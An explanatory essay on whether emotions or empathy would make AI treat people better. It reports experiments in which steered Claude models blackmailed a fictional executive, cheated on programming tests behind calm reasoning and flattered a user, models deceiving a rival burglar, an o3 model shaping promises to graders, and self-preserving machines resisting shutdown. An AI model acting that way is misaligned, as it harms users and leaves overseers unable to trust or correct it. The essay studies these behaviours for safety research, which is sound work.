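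Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, recommend that an AI helping people change their habits should talk to them, because past behaviour can't show a machine how someone would like to behave but doesn't yet. In their example, a user called John tells his exercise assistant that he doesn't like his schedule. The assistant asks whether he has lost his motivation, and he says he only wants more variety and would like to add swimming. If the assistant had seen only missed workouts or a bored face, it might have stopped reminding him. Chen and colleagues tested the idea by discussing imaginary dialogues with focus groups, so their study is better evidence about what users would want from such conversations than about whether the conversations would work.

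Emotions are most useful for learning about things that people don't think to mention. Few passengers could say at what speed a bend becomes frightening, but their pulses would give a fair idea. Reactions are also quick and effortless, whereas hardly anyone would answer a questionnaire after every bend. A car that detected a passenger tensing up could slow down at once and then ask what was wrong, since she might be reacting to its speed or to a worry unrelated to the drive.

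## Would an AI with something like emotions treat people better?

A car that slows down when its passenger tenses up uses her emotions as evidence and needs none of its own. Some researchers want to go further and build concern for people into machines, modelled on the emotions that make people care for one another. This was hard to test when no machine had anything much like an emotion. Language models now have functional emotions, which are internal states that influence behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the model feels anything.

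### Emotion concepts inside Claude

The best evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for emotions in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and for each word had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a letter hidden in a used book. The main character had to feel the emotion, but the story couldn't name it or use a direct synonym, so the emotion had to come through in what the character did, said and thought.

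The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over each one, leaving out the opening, where the emotion might not be clear yet. If $\bar a_e$ is the average activity for stories about emotion $e$, the direction for that emotion is

$$v_e = \bar a_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar a_k$$

Subtracting the average across all emotions removes what the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral conversations. They call the resulting directions emotion vectors.

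Several checks suggest that vectors found this way do more than detect emotional vocabulary. In one, a user writes that he feels great because some Tylenol has cured his pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" vector rose, even though the user still sounded cheerful. In another check, activity just before Claude began its answer predicted the answer's emotional content better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). So the vectors respond to what a situation means, and they distinguish the user's mood from the tone of Claude's reply.

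Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion mattered for the next few words. They didn't find a lasting mood, and a detector trained to pick up a character's emotion at all times gave messy results on ordinary documents. The same vectors represented the emotions of Claude, the user and fictional characters. The researchers compare the model to an author keeping track of characters, one of whom is Claude. They don't claim that the model feels anything, and they point out that human emotions involve a body and usually last longer than a sentence.

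### Turning the emotions up and down

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activity while it worked, a method called steering. They first measured its preferences by offering it 64 activities in pairs and rating each activity as if it were a chess player. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a change of $\Delta$ points means that an activity which used to be an even match for another now wins with probability

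$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

This is about 77% for "blissful" and 15% for "hostile".

Steering also changed how the model treated people. For the story about the executive and his affair, the researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test too readily to blackmail anyone. They also set programming tasks the model could complete only by cheating. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast, but it could pass by writing a program that worked only for the kind of list in the tests. The table gives the results for one version of the blackmail story and for the list task. Each added or subtracted vector was 5% as large as the network's typical activity.

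| Change to the model's activity | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Over seven programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly boosted.

Steering shows that an emotion vector can change the model's behaviour, but the vector's usual effect may be smaller. The researchers also ran six versions of the blackmail story 50 times each without steering, and the versions that produced more activity along the "desperate" vector generally led to more blackmail. They accept that many other things inside the model contribute to this behaviour.

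The result bears on the difference between knowing a value and being moved by it. In a typical unsteered run, the model decided it shouldn't jump to conclusions about the executive and left him alone. Steering gave it no new information about him or about right and wrong, yet the steered model usually blackmailed him. In one run steered toward less calm, the model wrote in capitals that what it was doing was blackmail, and did it anyway. In people, emotion seems to help connect what they know to what they do. Claude apparently has something with a similar role, though it has no body and there is no evidence that it feels anything.

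### Bad conduct from good emotions

An obvious objection to giving machines emotions is that emotions include anger and fear. The study supports this objection, since desperation made the model more dangerous. The results did not clearly show that developers could solve the problem by keeping the pleasant emotions and removing the others.

An agent that never had anything like anger or nervousness might treat people worse. Suppressing the model's "nervous" vector led to more blackmail, and the model became confident and expressed few of the moral reservations it usually had even when it blackmailed someone. Moderate anger made blackmail more common, but strong anger made it less common, because the model was too enraged to bargain and told the whole company about the affair. When a user wanted features to get more money out of young, poorer players who were already spending heavily on a game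 of chance, the "angry" vector became active as the model worked out who would be hurt, before it refused.

Adding the "calm" vector reduced blackmail, but it also generally made the model more inclined to flatter, as did adding "happy" or "loving". Subtracting these vectors generally made it harsher. In one example, the researchers gave the model a message from someone who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested that the person was noticing coincidences and forgetting the misses. With more of the "loving" vector, it told them that their art connected past, present and future, and encouraged them to paint happier things.

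Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the emotional balance of a trusted adviser, who can disagree warmly. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, proposes monitoring models for spikes of desperation or panic as an early warning, and adding more examples of people coping well under pressure to the training text. It also warns against training models to hide emotion. When the researchers boosted the model's internal representation of "desperate", it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. Training a model to sound composed could therefore make it harder to supervise without making it safer.

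### Giving a machine something to lose

Claude's functional emotions came from human writing. In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio, the neurologist behind the somatic marker hypothesis, proposed another source for such emotions in robots. Living things survive by keeping their temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio would give robots vulnerable bodies and a similar need. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) explains the appeal by comparing such a robot with a language model. The model can read that its battery is low and ignore it, or read the opposite a moment later. A robot whose battery really is low can do less, whatever anyone tells it. Its states would matter to it in a way that a goal supplied from outside would not.

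Leonardo Christov-Moore, Damasio and several colleagues argued in 2023 that vulnerability could also lead to empathy. They worried that a machine that recognised distress and expressed sympathy, but had no feelings, would behave like a sociopath. They wanted machines that could be harmed and so could learn to share the distress of others.

These are two separate steps. Let $D_\text{self}$ measure how far a machine is from its own balance and $D_\text{other}$ how far a person is from theirs. An empathic machine would try to keep this total low:

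$$D_\text{self} + e\,D_\text{other}$$

If the machine gives weight $e$ to a person's balance, it would accept a loss of $c$ to its own balance to improve the person's by $b$ whenever $eb > c$. A vulnerable body supplies $D_\text{self}$, the term for the machine's own balance, but it doesn't make $e$ greater than zero. A landlord who has been cold in his own flat may still leave a tenant's boiler off. Psychopaths also have bodies to keep in balance, yet they can be indifferent to other people's suffering. Vulnerability might help a machine understand harm, but the proposal still needs some reason for the machine to care about harm to others.

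Vulnerability also carries a risk. Nearly any agent has an instrumental reason to survive, but a homeostatic machine would want to protect itself for its own sake. Zare, who thinks a machine needs something at stake before its emotions can properly be its own, warns that "a self-preserving system can be dangerous". Such a machine would have a real reason to be desperate when facing shutdown, whereas the model's desperation in the blackmail story concerned a fictional character.

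This motive is hard to design away. If being switched off counts as the worst possible imbalance, the machine will resist it. If it counts as perfect balance, a machine whose only goal is to stay in balance should switch itself off at once, since anything it does while running could upset that balance. Designers could choose a value in between, but they would have to get it right for every situation the machine might face. They could instead make the machine's balance depend on the condition of the people around it. That would give it a motive to look after them, but it might also learn to interfere with whatever measured their condition, as Hibbard's machine would have done with smiles.

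### Treating others as oneself

Another approach tries to produce empathy by changing how a network represents people. Neuroscientists have found that parts of the brain respond similarly to one's own distress and to other people's. The similarity is greater in people who have done something extraordinarily generous and smaller in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to create this kind of overlap in language models.

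Their test puts the model in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains an expensive object and another contains a cheap one. The model's goal is to steal the expensive object. Bob wants to steal it too, and he asks the model where it is. Sending him to the wrong room counts as deception.

For training, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whom they were about. In one version, the model plans to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to him. If $a$ is the network's activity at a chosen layer, made up of $d$ numbers, the training reduces

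$$L = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(a_j^{\text{self}} - a_j^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

This is zero when the network processes both versions identically. The formula has no term for honesty. The researchers then tested the models with objects and rooms that weren't in the training data, and in a separate story about a treasure hunt.

| Model | Deceived Bob before training | When told to be honest | After training | In the treasure hunt, after training |
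|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Before training, all three models deceived the other character in the treasure hunt almost every time. The method eliminated this deception in the two larger models but had no effect on the smallest. It also slightly reduced the larger models' general ability. All three could still usually distinguish what Bob believed from what they knew, although the largest model's score on that test fell from 100% to 95%.

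These are large effects for such simple training, but the models learned only a narrow kind of concern, which was to give Bob the advice they would give themselves. This works when Bob's goals match the model's, but someone who loves peanuts shouldn't offer them to a friend with an allergy. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their stories were simple, and they haven't tested the method on a model that conceals its intentions over a long period.

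*Artificial Empathy* (2026) calls the method "primarily intuition-driven" and objects that it depends on finding the right representations of self and other. The Anthropic study suggests that finding them might be hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one set of directions for the emotions of whoever was speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the emotions of the other party. Neither set was specific to Claude. The researchers may have missed a representation that was, but if a model has no stable representation of itself, its representation of other people has nothing to overlap with.

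### Would the overlap last?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that overlap, even where it exists, would produce lasting concern. In *Against empathy-by-default*, he compares tofu with feta. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta because they look alike, but the first bite corrects the mistake. He argues that a baby who likes hugs might similarly enjoy seeing someone else get one at first, but the pleasure disappears once its brain learns that other people's hugs don't feel like anything. The two situations still have a lot in common in the brain, but only one brings a reward, and the brain is very good at learning such differences.

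A small experiment fits this prediction. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for an artificial version of mirror neurons, which are brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another animal do it. The setting was a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, hop forward, catch flies for energy and can give energy to each other. Wyrick trained small networks on about six million positions from the game to choose Frog's best action. Each artificial neuron $n$ received a score

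$$\min(\Delta_{\text{Frog}},\ \Delta_{\text{Toad}})$$

where each $\Delta$ is how much more active the neuron became when that character was in distress. A neuron that responded only to Frog's own distress therefore scored nothing. In one network, the activity of a typical high scorer rose from 0.003 when neither was in distress to 0.054 when Frog was and 0.039 when Toad was, giving it a score of about 0.036.

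So even tiny networks can develop shared representations of distress. But the pattern was strongest early in training, when the network had only just become competent, and it faded as the network improved, much as Byrnes would expect. In the network Wyrick examined most closely, the neuron that most strongly collected the mirror signals served self-preservation, and helping depended more on neurons that distinguished Frog from Toad. The network also didn't need sympathy to help, because the training data labelled when helping was the correct action.

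Another experiment by Carauleanu and colleagues partly answers Byrnes. They trained a simulated agent to lure a partner into a trap, then trained it to increase self-other overlap while still rewarding it for the deception. The agent then behaved much like one that had never had any reason to deceive. Overlap can therefore persist despite a reward that works against it, at least while training continues to promote it. Byrnes allows for something like this, since he accepts that a special mechanism could prevent learning from correcting the mistake. Developers would have to keep that mechanism running in an agent that might do better without it.

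### Rewarding thoughts as well as actions

Byrnes thinks that human kindness comes from such mechanisms, and he wants to learn how they work so that AI developers can copy them. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that nearly all the rewards researchers currently use are flawed because they depend only on what a system visibly does. A penalty for lying is then the same as a penalty for getting caught, so the system learns to avoid getting caught. The late version of o3, which kept or broke its promise according to what it thought graders wanted, was at least moving toward this behavior.

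People can receive a reward or a punishment from a thought. Byrnes explains this with spiders. Genes can build a brain that reacts to the sight of a spider, but they can't build a detector for a spider behind the sofa. The reaction spreads from the sight to the thought of a nearby spider, so closing your eyes doesn't help, and you stay uneasy until you deal with it. He thinks sympathy works similarly, so that believing a friend is suffering hurts even if she is in another country and will never know whether you helped.

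He imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a button each day. On the first day, pressing it puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV, so he presses it. By the tenth day, pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would find out. He thinks an AI that had repeatedly got away with breaking small rules would have learned to press the button.

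This addresses the central difficulty with a powerful AI, which is how it will behave once nobody can check. But to copy the human arrangement, developers would need a reward that depended on the system's thoughts, and therefore a way to read them. A capable system might learn to produce thoughts that score well, just as current models learn to produce answers that score well. Byrnes says he doesn't have all the answers.

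People also find ways to avoid feeling sympathy. A reader of *Against empathy-by-default* observes that you can avoid sharing somebody's distress by not thinking about it, and that this has almost no downside for you if the other person has no power. An AI that had taken over would be dealing with people who had no power. It might also be able to switch off its sympathy, much as some alcoholics take a drug to stop themselves enjoying alcohol. But if it already cared about people, it would have a reason not to, since it could foresee that they would suffer.

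Some human instincts are unkind. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes a "compassion / spite circuit" that supplies four kinds of reward: sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. Another reader gives a mild example. When he suddenly turns round a game he was losing, he vividly pictures his opponent's dismay and chuckles. Picturing the dismay more accurately wouldn't make him sorry for it. Developers who copied these instincts would have to separate sympathy from spite, which may be difficult if one circuit produces both.

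### Mothers and babies

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it something like maternal instincts. A mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expected a superintelligent mother wouldn't want to lose her instinct, because she wouldn't want her child to die. He admitted he didn't know how to build such an AI.

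Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years. He wanted systems whose basic design let them pursue only goals that people set, within fixed limits. The main limits would be empathy and submission to humans, with many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compared these limits to the drives that evolution has built into animals.

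Hinton proposes an agent that cares about people and acts on its own judgement, whereas LeCun would keep the agent obedient. LeCun's version leaves people in charge, but it assumes that engineers can define empathy precisely enough for a machine to obey. Empathy is harder to specify than a rule against running people over, and a powerful system would look for the easiest way to satisfy whatever definition the engineers chose.

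Fei-Fei Li, a leading researcher in computer vision, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference. She thought motherhood was the wrong way to frame the problem, and wanted AI that protected people's dignity and their ability to decide for themselves. She seems right about what the comparison implies. A baby controls its mother only in the sense that she comes when it cries, while she decides where it lives, what it eats and whom it sees. Babies grow up and take over these decisions, but people might never catch up with a superintelligence. Even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly and people were safe and well fed, they would have permanently lost power.

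Maternal instinct is also not fully reliable in humans. Some mothers neglect or harm their children, and most of the rest don't feel the same devotion to other people's children. An AI with maternal feelings for its own company or users could be ruthless on their behalf.

### Whom would an empathic AI care about?

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* that this bias is typical of empathy. He means emotional empathy, which people feel more readily for those who are attractive, similar to them or of the same nationality. It also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people affected, since one child with a name and a face moves people more than a statistic about thousands. Bloom thinks public policy would be fairer if people put empathy aside.

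The formula $U = G + wH$ hides this problem because it treats humanity as a single thing. Separate weights make it visible:

$$U = G + \sum_i w_i H_i$$

Suppose an AI gives its user a weight of 1 and each other person a weight of one-millionth. If it had to choose between the user's life and the lives of 900,000 strangers, it would save the user. Its weights sound generous only when added up across all eight billion other people, who together count for 8,000 times as much as the user.

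Bloom's alternative is compassion, a concern for people and a wish to help them without sharing their pain. If your friend's child has drowned, you can comfort your friend without feeling the same grief. He cites experiments by the neuroscientist Tania Singer in which people trained to share others' suffering felt worse, even about everyday situations, while people trained to respond with warmth felt better and became more altruistic. He also cites a review in which differences in empathy accounted for only 1% of the variation in aggression. He adds that autistic people often score low on empathy but show no tendency to exploit others and often have strong moral codes.

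*How the case against empathy overreaches* (2023) replies that evidence about how people's empathy usually works doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. Other defenders point out that people can deliberately imagine how a distant stranger feels, so reason can widen their sympathy. This reply is stronger for machines, because an AI can count how many people are affected and its developers needn't copy a preference for attractive faces. But training could easily bring the bias back, because an AI spends its time with its users and they rate its answers. The "loving" version of Claude showed this short-sighted kindness to the person in front of it when it encouraged their belief in prophetic paintings.

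Bloom's distinction also weakens the case for building feelings into machines. If compassion does most of the good and doesn't require sharing another's pain, people need an AI to give each person's interests large and fairly equal weight. Copying human empathy is one possible way to make an AI give weight to people's interests, but it would also copy the unevenness of human empathy.

### A mood is not a character

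Even an AI with the right emotions might not have them reliably. Zare draws on Aristotle's distinction between two people who both do the right thing. One has to overcome a contrary desire, while the other has developed so that feeling and judgement agree. They look the same from outside until something tests them. Aristotle called the second person virtuous, because virtue is a stable disposition to feel and act well.

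Zare argues that current language models have functional emotions but no character of this kind, and that character would also require three things: something at stake for the system itself, a continuing history that changes it, and a lasting model of itself that connects that history to its values. Evidence on current models fits this view. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in the model they studied, and a small intervention changed it from never blackmailing to usually blackmailing. Zare also cites research in which language models expressed less stable values as conversations grew longer.

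The diagnosis is more convincing than the list of requirements, which Zare says is supported by argument rather than demonstration. A model can have lasting dispositions without a lasting mood, because its connection strengths can store them. Training Claude on ethical advice changed how it behaved in situations that the advice never mentioned. People who live with an AI mainly need it to treat them well reliably, and it isn't obvious that this requires an autobiography. Giving an AI something at stake would also bring back the motive for self-preservation, and this AI would have a long memory of how people had treated it. Zare accepts that the same design could produce a stable character devoted to domination or deception.

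Zare proposes tests that could help answer this question. One would compare an agent that is running out of computing time with one that has only read that it is, to see whether the real shortage changes its planning in ways that the description doesn't. Another would push a model's internal state away from normal for a sustained period, then stop and check whether the model recovers in new situations that contain no reminder of how it should behave. Researchers would run the same test on a second model that behaved equally well in ordinary evaluations but had learned only to satisfy evaluators. If both recovered in the same way, the test would have failed to distinguish good character from good performance. Recovery alone wouldn't be reassuring, since a model with a settled habit of blackmail could return to that habit just as reliably.
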